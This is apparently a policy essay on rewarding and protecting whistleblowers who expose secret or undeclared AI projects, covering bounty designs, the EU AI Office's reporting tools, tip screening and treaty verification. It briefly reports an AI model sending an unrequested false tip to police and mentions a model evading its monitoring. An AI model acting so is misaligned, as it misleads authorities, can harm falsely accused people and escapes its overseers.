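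Suppose an insider reports an illegal sale of $100 million in AI servers. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so the maximum fine is $200 million. If the bill gave her a 30% share of that fine, and she had a 10% chance of being paid, her reward would be worth $6 million on average, which is more than the researcher's cost of $2 million. A 10% share would be worth $2 million, which would only cover that cost.

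Many smugglers could not pay such a fine. IAPS notes that they often use small resellers in places like Singapore and Malaysia, which may have little money and no presence in the United States. But it adds that large American server makers and distributors may also have broken the rules, and that many foreign firms have American assets or customers. The reward would therefore work best against established companies and worst against the temporary front companies that a secret project might prefer. Some people report such companies even when a reward is unlikely. In March 2025, for example, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of servers after an anonymous tip.

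Representatives Tom Kean (R-New Jersey) and Julie Johnson (D-Texas) announced a companion bill in December 2025. Its cosponsors included the senior members of both parties on the committee that deals with China, according to Kean's office (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved an amended version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, four weeks before the Senate passed its bill unanimously. The legislative tracker wtfvote.us lists that committee vote as the House bill's latest action (*Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). Like S. 1792, the House bill will lapse unless both chambers pass the same text by 3 January 2027.

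### When secret research breaks no rule

Even if the bill becomes law, it will not reward anyone for revealing a secret model trained on chips that its developer bought legally. The SEC's programme would not either, unless the company had also misled investors. A percentage reward is a share of a fine, and a company that breaks no rule is not fined. *F* is then zero, so raising the whistleblower's share from 30% to 90% does not increase the reward.

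Governments could make concealment a violation, pay fixed bounties from other funds, or use fine-insured bounties, in which insurers pay the fines to whistleblowers. The amounts below are what a researcher motivated only by money would need to come forward, with $2 million to lose and a 10% chance of being paid.

| Scheme | Who pays the reward | What must happen first | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
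| Duty to declare, with a 30% reward | The violator | The government collects a fine | Fine of $67 million |
| Fixed bounty | The government or donors | Someone confirms the information | Bounty of $20 million |
| Fine-insured bounty | The violator's insurer | A court or agency finds a violation | Fine of $20 million |

### A duty to declare

A law could require developers to list every model above a compute threshold, including internal ones, and fine them for leaving one off. The research would stay legal and its details confidential. To report a violation, an engineer would need to show only that the model existed and that the company had not declared it, not that the model was dangerous.

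The fine would have to grow with the size of the company. A fine of 2% of annual revenue would be $100 million for a developer with $5 billion in revenue. The researcher's 30% share would be $30 million, and with a 10% chance of payment it would be worth $3 million on average, enough to cover her $2 million cost. A new company might have no revenue, so the law could base its fine on the cost of the computing it used.

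Developers would object that such large fines could punish clerical errors. A company that trains hundreds of experimental models might lose track of one. The law could let companies correct their lists without penalty until an investigation begins, and keep the largest fines for deliberate concealment. However, this would reduce the reward for a whistleblower who could show that a model was missing from the list but not that managers had hidden it on purpose.

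Beri and Baker also warn that introducing very high fines and rewards all at once could turn AI companies against later rules, and that companies might cite a generous whistleblower programme as a reason to resist audits. They suggest starting with a few laws and adding others gradually. A government could follow this advice by covering few models at first but setting large fines. If it began with small fines, few well-paid insiders would have a financial reason to report, and the programme might look like a failure.

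A duty to declare would still miss projects below the threshold. The eight-chip experiment in an office would fall far below a threshold of 10^25 operations. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover thousands of ordinary research groups.

### Fixed bounties

A fixed bounty could reward information about research that breaks no rule. A government might offer $4 million for proof that a company has an unannounced model with certain dangerous abilities. The payment would depend only on whether the information was true and useful, so the chance of being paid should be higher than with a share of a fine. If that chance were 50%, a $4 million bounty would be worth $2 million to the researcher, which matches her cost. The Justice Department also sets limits on its payments in advance, but it pays only when there has been a crime.

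Philanthropists could fund bounties where governments will not, but they cannot protect the people they pay. An engineer who sold a charity a trade secret about lawful research could face a lawsuit and perhaps criminal charges. She would be safer if she reported to a cleared authority and the charity paid her once the authority confirmed the information. Even then, American trade secret law might not give her immunity, because the research was lawful. Lawmakers would need to extend the immunity to such reports before donors could safely offer money.

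Companies could reasonably object that the state would be paying people to break lawful promises. The state could respond by paying only for a short list of facts, such as a model's existence or its failure in a serious safety test, and never for weights or training methods. The company would pay no fine and its competitors would learn nothing. Whether the company's loss of secrecy is justified depends on how dangerous such models are, which the watchdog is still trying to find out.

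Fixed bounties are also easier to cheat. IAPS argues that people are very unlikely to stage export violations for a reward, because the money comes out of the violator's own fine. (An employee could still secretly encourage her employer to break the law, since she would collect the reward and the employer would pay the fine.) With a fixed bounty there may be no fine, so a developer and a friend could stage a secret project and share the money.

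The risk that a team will fake a secret project to collect the reward depends on the project's cost. Nobody would build a $3.8 billion data centre to collect $4 million, but the chips for an eight-chip experiment cost about $240,000, so a team could fake a project of that size and make a large profit. The reward for revealing a small project therefore has to be small, even though an insider may be the only person who can reveal it. Paying only for results that took real skill to produce would make cheating harder, but it would require expert judges.

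### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson proposed fine-insured bounties as a general way to enforce laws. Anyone who might break a law would have to carry insurance that pays the fine, and the fine would go to whoever exposes the violation. The website Extinction Bounties promotes the idea for catastrophic risks, including AI. Developers of prohibited AI would face fines comparable to the harm they might cause, and the first person to expose them would collect the money.

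Insurers would then have a reason to supervise developers. Suppose the fine for training a prohibited model is $200 million and an insurer thinks there is a 5% chance each year that it will have to pay. It must charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected cost. If the developer lets the insurer's auditors inspect its computing records and the chance falls to 1%, the premium could fall to $2 million, saving the developer $8 million a year. Insurance would also mean that the whistleblower would not have to worry about the developer going bankrupt before paying.

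Giving the whole reward to the first person who reports would also discourage delay, since an insider who waited for the fine to grow could lose the reward to a colleague. But a second witness, whose evidence might settle the case, would have no financial reason to come forward. The SEC avoids this problem by dividing awards among everyone whose information helped.

Extinction Bounties expects the scheme to make laboratories places of "extreme scrutiny and suspicion", where any colleague or intern might be collecting evidence. It considers this an advantage because secret projects depend on trust, but safety work does too. If an engineer finds that a model has evaded its monitoring, her colleagues need to hear about it quickly and write it down. If that record could cost the company $200 million, managers may restrict who sees the test results or stop running the tests. They would also have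 a strong reason to limit what each employee knows, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

This objection is weaker if companies are fined for hiding a result, not for finding it. An engineer could then discuss a failed test freely, and nobody could earn a bounty from it once the company had reported it to the regulator. Extinction Bounties, however, proposes punishing the development of unsafe AI itself and suggests leaving the exact definition somewhat vague. Insurers would struggle to price a vaguely defined violation, and employees could not tell whether they had seen one. A duty to declare results would give them a clearer rule.

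In practice, a fine also could not exceed what insurers could cover, which might be far less than the harm a dangerous model could do. *Extinction Bounties* suggests that even all the money in the world might be a lenient fine for risking human extinction, but no insurer could pay that.

Insurance also makes collusion easier. Suppose a developer pays the first $20 million of a $200 million fine and its insurer pays the rest. If the developer stages a violation and an employee reports it, the employee receives $200 million and together they gain $180 million. This would be fraud, and insurers would investigate suspicious claims, but a safer rule would pay the whistleblower less than the developer itself pays, for example $15 million when the developer pays $20 million. However, the researcher with a 10% chance of payment would then expect only $1.5 million, less than reporting would cost her.

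Finally, a project that hides from regulators will probably not buy insurance. When someone exposes it, there may be no insurer to pay the bounty, and the people behind the project may have no money. A public fund could pay instead, as some countries do for people hit by uninsured drivers. That would work like a fixed bounty, and a small team could try to cheat it the same way.

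## Receiving tips and checking them

A reward scheme should pay only for true tips, so someone has to check each tip without exposing the sender, spreading a model's secrets or giving the company time to delete the evidence.

The European Union has gone furthest in building a system for this. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a whistleblowing tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) described it as the world's first to specialise in AI. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, advised the office on the tool's policies, so its praise is not entirely independent.

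### From arrival to finding

Suppose an engineer believes her company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the AI Act's threshold for extra duties, and never notified the Commission. Her colleagues already use the model through the company's coding software.

She can report this without giving her name. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports and documents in any EU language and gives her a secure inbox, where she can answer officials' questions and follow her case anonymously. Three staff members receive all reports, according to AIWI, and they need her consent to share identifying information with anyone else. Her employer could still identify her if she writes from her work laptop or attaches a file that only she has opened, so an office should warn people about both risks before they upload anything.

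Officials then make a first judgement. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it has the power to handle the case, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would give American officials 60 days to judge whether a report is credible. At this stage, officials can mainly check whether the story is consistent. If the engineer says the training run kept 10,000 H100s busy for 15 weeks, her figures fit, because 3 × 10^25 operations would take about that long at a third of the chips' peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed, about half that time would also be plausible. If she says three days, officials should ask her about the figure before rejecting the report, since an honest witness can misremember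 a number.

The next job is to preserve the evidence. An office can compute a digital fingerprint of each file when it arrives, so it can later show that nobody has altered the file since. Records inside the company are harder to protect. The AI Office can order some companies to keep relevant data, but managers who receive the order will realize that someone may have talked. It therefore makes sense to first collect evidence from outside the company, such as permits and satellite images.

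After the technical checks, the office reports back to the engineer. The AI Office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that such deadlines matter because the main deterrent to whistleblowers is the belief that nobody will act. Officials may have to leave company secrets out of the reply, but they should say whether they disproved the claim or only failed to confirm it. An engineer who hears that her report was "unconfirmed" may know of another document that would settle the matter.

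### Evidence for a secret model and the power to get it

The AI Office would need more than one kind of evidence to establish everything the engineer has claimed, and a different legal power to obtain each kind.

| Evidence | What it could show | Power under the AI Act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | How much computation the model took, and when | Article 91: demand documents and information from the model's provider | The company selects what to hand over |
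| Chip and cloud records | Whether enough chips were busy for long enough | Article 91, for the provider's own records | A cloud company that only rents out chips is not the model's provider |
| Interviews | Who used the model, and for what | Article 75a: question staff during an inspection and record their answers | Covers certain AI systems, and only premises in the EU |
| Direct testing | What the model can do | Article 92: evaluate the model | Does not show when or how the company trained it |

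Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a provider must supply the information officials request and risks a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office first used this power in late August 2026. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security, and more than 30 other companies about their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

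If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office test the model itself. The office can also test a model to investigate serious risks, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, including every level of access that the company's employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they are looking at.

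A dishonest company could still give testers a weaker model and call it the secret one. The engineer could help expose this, because she might remember how the real model scored on a particular test. Forged training logs would have to match cloud invoices, electricity use and the accounts of several employees.

The Commission's power to conduct interviews is newer. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, written before lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, noted that the Commission could itself take statements or carry out inspections only when acting as a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices products on sale. The amendments gave it that role for some AI systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to retain data, even before formally opening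 an investigation.

These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. The coding software in the example would probably qualify if internal use counts as putting it into service, but a model that nobody had yet built into a system would not. If the company kept its records and staff in California, there might be nothing in Europe to inspect. California's and New York's AI laws give officials no comparable right to test a model.

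### The SEC's tips and a screening example

A popular programme can bring in a lot of tips to read. The SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, up from 18,354 in 2023 and 12,322 in 2022, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) records awards to 47 people that year.

That is one award for every 530 tips, but this ratio does not measure the share of tips that were useful. Investigating, going to court and collecting fines take years, so most of the 47 people had probably sent their tips well before 2024.

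Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips, and everyone else sent fewer than 11,000. The same two sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in 2025. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the office has only 30 to 50 employees to sift its tips. If those employees had split the 2024 tips equally and done no other work, each would have had between two and a half and four hours per tip.

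An AI office would receive fewer tips, but most of them could still be false. For example, an office might receive 2,000 tips in a year, of which 1%, or 20, are true. Its first screen might pass 90% of the true tips and reject 95% of the false ones.

| | True tips | False tips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| Passed by the screen | 18 | 99 | 117 |
| Rejected | 2 | 1,881 | 1,883 |

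Only 18 of the 117 tips that pass, or about 15%, are true. The screen is fairly accurate, but there are so many false tips that the 5% of them it wrongly passes outnumber the true ones. Passing the screen is therefore reason to investigate a company, but far from enough to punish it. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave about 16 true tips and five false ones.

If officials reread 100 rejected tips at random, they would have only about a one in ten chance of finding either of the two true ones. They could test the screen by slipping invented tips, modelled on real cases, into the queue and counting how many get through.

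Keeping rejected tips also lets officials compare them with later ones. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes Boeing employees who had each seen safety hazards but did not know about each other, so none could show how widespread the problem was. At an AI company, an engineer might report a model without knowing that it was undeclared, and an office with the list of declared models could tell that it was. The archive would need strong security because anyone who stole it could learn who had reported whom.

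### What happens when officials act on false tips

An innocent company can lose money, customers and its staff's trust if it is investigated by mistake. Givati found that false tips also weaken deterrence, though Beri and Baker stress that the number of false tips matters much less than how often they succeed.

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by hiding a model, and a company that hides one has a 30% chance of paying a $100 million fine. The expected fine for hiding is $30 million, which is more than the gain, so the company declares the model. Now suppose officials check tips carelessly, and an honest company has a 25% chance of paying the same fine because of a false tip. The expected fine for an honest company is then $25 million. Declaring the model saves only $5 million in expected fines, which is less than the $10 million gain from hiding it, so the company hides it.

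Rejecting too many tips also does harm. If officials demanded near-certain proof before asking a company any questions, they would rarely bother innocent companies, but insiders would learn that reporting was pointless. A better approach is to raise the standard of proof as the consequences for the company grow. A plausible tip can justify a request for documents, while a fine should require evidence that is convincing without the tip.

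### Too few experts and too many secrets

Understanding the evidence requires AI specialists, who are expensive. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic. The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If each of the 117 tips in the example took a specialist one week, the office would need between two and three full-time specialists to check them.

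The office can consult outside experts, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports it. But many of the best-qualified people have worked for AI developers, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with a provider in at least the previous 12 months. Consulting more outside experts also raises the risk that someone will leak the company's secrets or recognise the whistleblower.

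A tip can be dangerous if it contains model weights or a method for making a weapon. An office can reduce this risk by first asking for a description, with names, dates and the location of the files, and then using its legal powers to get the files from the company. Anything dangerous that arrives anyway should go onto a computer with no network connection. Wilson and colleagues point out that the result of a safety test may not be a trade secret even if the testing method is. An insider who is unsure what she can say could use Third Opinion, an AIWI service that puts anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information.

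But a tip without documents looks more like a false one, and the company may delete the files before officials ask for them.

### False tips from rivals and machines

Competitors have a reason to report each other, whether or not the accusation is true. They may also know a lot, because they hire each other's staff and study each other's products. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect whistleblowers whatever their motive. Officials should likewise judge a rival's evidence on its merits.

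It is reasonable to require companies to sign their accusations. The AI Office has a separate channel for businesses that build products on another company's model, and it requires them to identify themselves and give contact details. This makes malicious complaints riskier, but a small business that depends on the model may stay silent. A rival could also get around the rule by posing as an anonymous insider. Follow-up questions about details that only an employee would know offer some protection, as do penalties for deliberate lies, but penalties for honest mistakes would deter the people the office most needs to hear from.

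One person can easily produce thousands of plausible reports with a language model. The SEC's two most prolific senders show how many tips two people can add to a queue, though the SEC has not said how they wrote them. A model may even send a false tip without being asked, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did to the Philadelphia police. If someone added 18,000 false machine-written tips to the 2,000 in the example, the same screen would pass 18 true tips and 999 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the passed tips would be true, and checking each for a week would occupy more than 20 specialists.

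The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. This power does little to stop senders who never claim an award. An office could group near-identical reports, limit how many it accepts from each inbox, and spend time only on senders who answer questions. But some frightened insiders would stop replying, and the office would then stop pursuing their reports. Rejecting any report that seems to be machine-written would be worse, because an honest engineer might use AI to translate her report or disguise her writing style.

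### When the tip itself identifies the sender

Anonymity offers little protection when only a few people know the reported fact, as with the eight-chip experiment. As soon as officials asked about the experiment, managers could start guessing who reported it.

Officials can hide the reason for a question by asking it widely. For example, the AI Office could ask 30 developers to list all their internal models, so that no company could tell whether a tip had prompted the request. But then 29 other companies have to answer, and a small staff has to read what they send. Officials can also wait until more people know the fact, though a dangerous model might stay in use in the meantime.

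A whistleblower's documents could expose her later in the case. Once the European Commission sends a company its preliminary findings, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted file, though they are not allowed to show it to the company. Under the Commission's 2026 regulation, anyone who volunteered documents counts as having agreed to this access. The regulation has no separate rule for whistleblowers, but in exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold a document if releasing it would harm whoever supplied it more than the company's defence justifies.

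The AI Office therefore may not always be able to keep its promise to ask for consent. It could reduce this risk by using the engineer's report only as a lead and building its case on records from the company. This takes longer, and it fails if the engineer has the only surviving copy of the records.

### How the European channels compare

The whistleblowing tool is one of three channels that the AI Office runs.

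| | Whistleblower tool | Complaints tool | Channel for businesses using another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | People with a professional connection to a provider | Any person or organisation | Businesses that build AI systems on the model |
| **Anonymous?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Deadlines** | Receipt in 7 working days, decision on competence in 14, feedback in 3 to 6 months | None stated | None stated |
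| **Follow-up** | Questions and progress reports through a secure inbox | Reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit | Reference number, and a chance to comment before the Commission closes formal proceedings |

The whistleblower tool is the strongest on anonymity and deadlines. But the regulation lets a business that complains under its own name object before the Commission drops formal proceedings, a right it doesn't give to an anonymous engineer.

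People outside the EU can use the whistleblower tool too, although Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes that the AI Office cannot protect American workers from retaliation. The office also pays no rewards. AIWI wrote at the launch that it could not verify the confidentiality protections in practice. Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities regularly publish how many reports they receive, how long the reports take to handle and what results from them. Insiders could then judge the tool by its results.

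Outside researchers have no channel designed for them. Suppose a research group concludes from chip purchases and satellite images that a company has probably trained an undeclared model. The researchers cannot use the whistleblower tool because they have no professional connection to the company, and they cannot complain as downstream providers because they do not build products on the model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to them but excludes complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model providers. They could still write to the AI Office, but they would not have the secure inbox or a promised date for a reply.

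## Rewards for exposing secret state projects and treaty violations

An engineer who reports a company's undeclared model to the European AI Office can expect officials to want the information. But if the model belongs to her own government, the people who should punish the violation may have ordered it, and telling a foreign authority may be a crime. Chelsea Manning, an American soldier who gave military files to WikiLeaks, was sentenced to 35 years under the Espionage Act and served about seven. Edward Snowden, who exposed the PRISM programme, was charged under the same law and obtained asylum in Russia, as the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review recounts.

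A reward paid as a percentage of a fine would not work for secret state projects, because a government will not fine itself for a project it is hiding. An insider who exposes one risks prison, exile and harm to her family. Someone outside the country would have to pay her, and would first have to check her claim about a site that her government controls.

### Why informants matter most for covert projects

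*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that governments could use to check compliance with an international ban on some AI research. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Eight of the methods target covert projects. Among these, he puts whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering second, and judges that these two would probably work best.

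One reason Scher gives is that inspectors can review training code, monitor chips or station auditors only at places they already know about. Research also needs few chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100s. Researchers are easier to track because, by his estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of them matter to frontier AI. Reporting channels and intelligence agencies also exist already, while many ways of monitoring chips still need substantial development.

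Scher ranked the methods by informally weighing costs and benefits, so the ranking does not estimate how many secret projects informants would reveal. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify such a ban, and he considers secret data centres the hardest problem. That problem would get harder if AI systems could do most AI research, because a covert project would then need chips but very few researchers who could report it.

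He also guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That would leave fewer projects to find, but the people who carried on would probably be the most committed, or the most loyal to their government, and so the least likely to talk.

Inspectors might get another chance if a covert team needed a large, monitored data centre to train its final model, because they could then check the training code for undeclared methods. A state with a big enough secret data centre could avoid this check.

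### Giving state employees a safe way to talk

Ordinary encrypted messages may not protect an employee whose government has a camera in her office and spyware on her computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that foreign inspectors secure a building near her workplace and that her government agree to send relevant staff there regularly. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could tell who had something to report.

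Inside, the inspectors would ask her to check the parts of her government's declaration about her own work, so she could notice if her model was missing. She would read it on a computer that both sides guarded but whose screen neither could see. She could describe a violation but not hand over model weights or code.

A government might send only loyal staff, or actors pretending to be engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the people sent against publication records and testing whether they know what their jobs require. Anyone who took part in the deception could also report it.

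These visits belong to a scheme with six largely independent layers of verification. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, and two use devices attached to the chips. The other three rely mainly on people: whistleblowers, interviews in which employees might accidentally reveal something, and national intelligence agencies. The chip-based layers need years of work, but states could set up the human ones fairly quickly. Scher and Thiergart similarly rated whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year.

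Baker and colleagues write that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, but their more detailed discussion supports a weaker claim about the human layers. They note that hundreds of people work on a large AI model (OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini), but a state could use a much smaller team, vet its members and watch them closely. They say it is unclear whether rewards and asylum would overcome such a determined effort.

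Informants would still make other forms of cheating riskier. For example, a state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but it might need help from one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres, and that company's staff could report it. Even if AI replaced every engineer, a project would probably still have leaders, builders and maintenance workers who could inform on it.

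### The whistleblower and inspection articles in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and research that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign it.

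Article X covers anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including public officials, contractors and suppliers. It also covers relatives and close associates who are at risk because of the report. Member states would have to protect these people from dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment and violence. Mistreating them or revealing a protected identity without authorisation would itself violate the treaty. Members would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, safe-conduct travel documents and help with secure transit. Existing nuclear safeguards offer much less. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from her own government.

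A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Meanwhile, officials from another member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove a truckload of chips, but staff could delete training logs in minutes. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

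The voting rule is a bigger weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. No country has ever requested one. Under the draft AI treaty, the United States and China would have to rely on their own intelligence services to check each other, which the text explicitly allows.

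Article X promises "incentives" but does not mention money. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that states could pay whistleblowers, but that this might look like paying citizens to defect.

### Szilard's rewards and Rotblat's duty to report

The physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1946 that citizens help verify arms control, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop. In *On Disarmament*, a paper for a 1961 meeting of scientists, he doubted that even unlimited numbers of foreign inspectors could find bombs that the Soviet government wanted to hide.

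Szilard imagined the American president going on television to say that overzealous officials might have hidden bombs in breach of a disarmament treaty, and that finding them was a patriotic duty. Anyone who revealed a major violation would receive a million dollars tax-free (more than $10 million today) and could move abroad with their family and the money. He thought this would work in America, but feared that Soviet citizens would not believe any agency could be acting against their government's orders. After discussing the idea with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1960, he believed Moscow would consider making it possible for its citizens to report violations, but he had not decided whether this could succeed.

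He also saw that people would stop looking if there was nothing to find, so he suggested a game in which small committees would hide real bombs and citizens would earn rewards for finding them. The committees would be allowed to lie and threaten, and would earn a bonus equal to their salaries for as long as the bombs stayed hidden. Sealed records held by an international commission would show which bombs were part of the game, and other countries could open a random sample to learn how long a hidden bomb usually lasted.

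The game would measure the share of hidden projects that a watchdog finds, which the watchdog cannot learn from its list of successes. If a country hid 20 clusters of AI chips under similar rules and its citizens reported 12 within a year, that would suggest a yearly detection rate of 60%. Szilard argued that a real violator could hide its work no better than the game's committees. But someone who reports a decoy does not expect to go to prison for it, so the rate for real secret projects could be much lower.

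Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project before it finished, revived the idea after the Cold War. His *Societal Verification* (1993) argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should make reporting violations both a right and a legal duty in every member country. An informant would then be obeying her country's law when she spoke to the international authority. Rotblat also wanted scientists to watch, much as Flyorov had from abroad, for colleagues who suddenly changed jobs or stopped publishing.

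Rotblat's evidence that people would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons was a 1958 poll in six democracies. In every country, at least half of the respondents said they would. Across all six, 84% of scientists and engineers said so, compared with 69% of everyone else. Because the question was hypothetical and answering yes carried no risk, the poll is better evidence that people approved of reporting than that they would risk their careers or freedom to do it.

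Rotblat acknowledged that most people expected citizen reporting to fail in dictatorships. But he argued that a country such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq would have to either refuse the treaty, which would look like an admission that it wanted the bomb, or accept monitoring offices that its citizens could reach. Refusing an AI treaty may reveal less, because a government could have commercial reasons not to sign. A monitoring office also helps little if the police photograph everyone who enters, which is why Baker and colleagues want large numbers of staff to visit.

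States have not adopted Rotblat's plan for societal verification. A model nuclear weapons convention drafted by campaigners includes citizen reporting and a right to asylum, according to Transcend's *Protecting Whistleblowers*. But the countries that negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause". The plan therefore has no track record, and the closest evidence comes from people who exposed state programmes without it.

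### Mordechai Vanunu and Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear plant near Dimona. In 1986 he described the plant's work to the Sunday Times of London and gave the newspaper photographs he had taken secretly. Experts consulted by the newspaper concluded from this evidence that Israel could have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. He later said he had wanted to save Israel from a "new holocaust", according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

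Israeli agents abducted the nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu in Italy in September 1986, and he served 18 years in prison for treason and espionage (Human Rights Watch, 2004). His trial was secret, and he spent the first eleven and a half years in solitary confinement, according to Amnesty International. After his release in 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving Israel or speaking to foreigners without permission. A decade later, he still could not enter an embassy or go within 500 metres of a border, harbour or airport (Amnesty International, 2014).

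Israel's high court refused to let Mordechai Vanunu leave the country, accepting the government's argument that he knew further secrets and wanted to reveal them (The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*). Norway later offered to let him live there with his wife, but Israel still barred him from going, according to Jewish News' *Nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu invited to immigrate to Norway*. Asylum does little for a whistleblower who cannot reach the country offering it, but Vanunu was already abroad when he talked to the newspaper, so protection at that point might have saved him.

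His disclosure revealed a great deal but changed little. Israel kept its weapons and its policy of neither confirming nor denying them. Because Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he had not exposed a treaty violation, and a reward or protection limited to violations would not have covered him. The draft AI treaty is broader, because it also protects reports of other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction.

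### The exposure of Natanz in 2002

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Natanz turned out to be a uranium enrichment plant. International inspectors visited it in February 2003 and later found that Iran had imported and processed nuclear material for years without declaring it.

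This disclosure had much larger consequences than Vanunu's. The UN Security Council repeatedly imposed sanctions on Iran, most of which it lifted after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme. Scher and colleagues also list the Stuxnet computer attack, which destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. One reason for the difference is that Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had a legal right to follow up the report. Iran also had powerful opponents who wanted to act on it.

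No one has publicly identified the original source of the Natanz disclosure, so outsiders cannot know what consequences that person faced. The group credited its own network inside Iran, while some journalists reported that Israeli intelligence had supplied the information. If a foreign agency did supply it, Natanz is an example of successful spying and only weak evidence about whether ordinary citizens will report their governments.

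A reward scheme would also have had trouble with this case. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because its agreement required notice only six months before nuclear material arrived. The clear violations emerged later, during inspections, so a reward for proving a violation might have paid nothing for the tip that started the case. The council's main member organisation was also on the American list of terrorist groups at the time, which would have made it very hard for an American fund to pay the council.

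### Asylum, visas and a reward fund

The proposals for protecting and paying informants differ most on money and anonymity.

| Proposal | Payment | Safety abroad | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's plan for the United Nations (1960 edition), quoted by Rotblat | Rewards under UN rules | Asylum, including family | Not addressed in the clause |
| Szilard | $1 million, tax-free | Freedom to leave with family and money | Not addressed |
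| Rotblat | Doubtful, apart from expenses | Legal protection at home | Disregarded |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | No sum promised | Asylum and safe travel, including family | Accepted |
| Baker and colleagues | Possible, once independently confirmed | Asylum or refugee status possible | Accepted |

For someone who risks prison, a safe way out can be worth more than a larger reward. Suppose an official considers being caught as bad as losing $50 million and thinks there is a 20% chance of it. Her expected loss is $10 million, so if she has an even chance of receiving the reward, it would need to be $20 million to offset that loss. If secure travel for her and her family reduced the chance of being caught to 5%, a $5 million reward would be enough. Including her family matters because a government can punish relatives who stay behind.

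Refugee law is currently poorly suited to protecting people who expose secret AI projects. To qualify as a refugee, a person must be outside her own country and fear persecution for a recognised reason. Scher and colleagues think states may need to amend the 1951 Refugee Convention or add an agreement to ensure that exposing an AI project counts as such a reason. A country could offer these whistleblowers visas sooner. The United States already has S visas for foreigners who help with serious criminal or terrorism investigations.

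Two older American laws are also precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring up to 100 defectors a year into the United States, plus their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The 1992 law is the weaker precedent because it selected people for their expertise and did not require them to expose anything.

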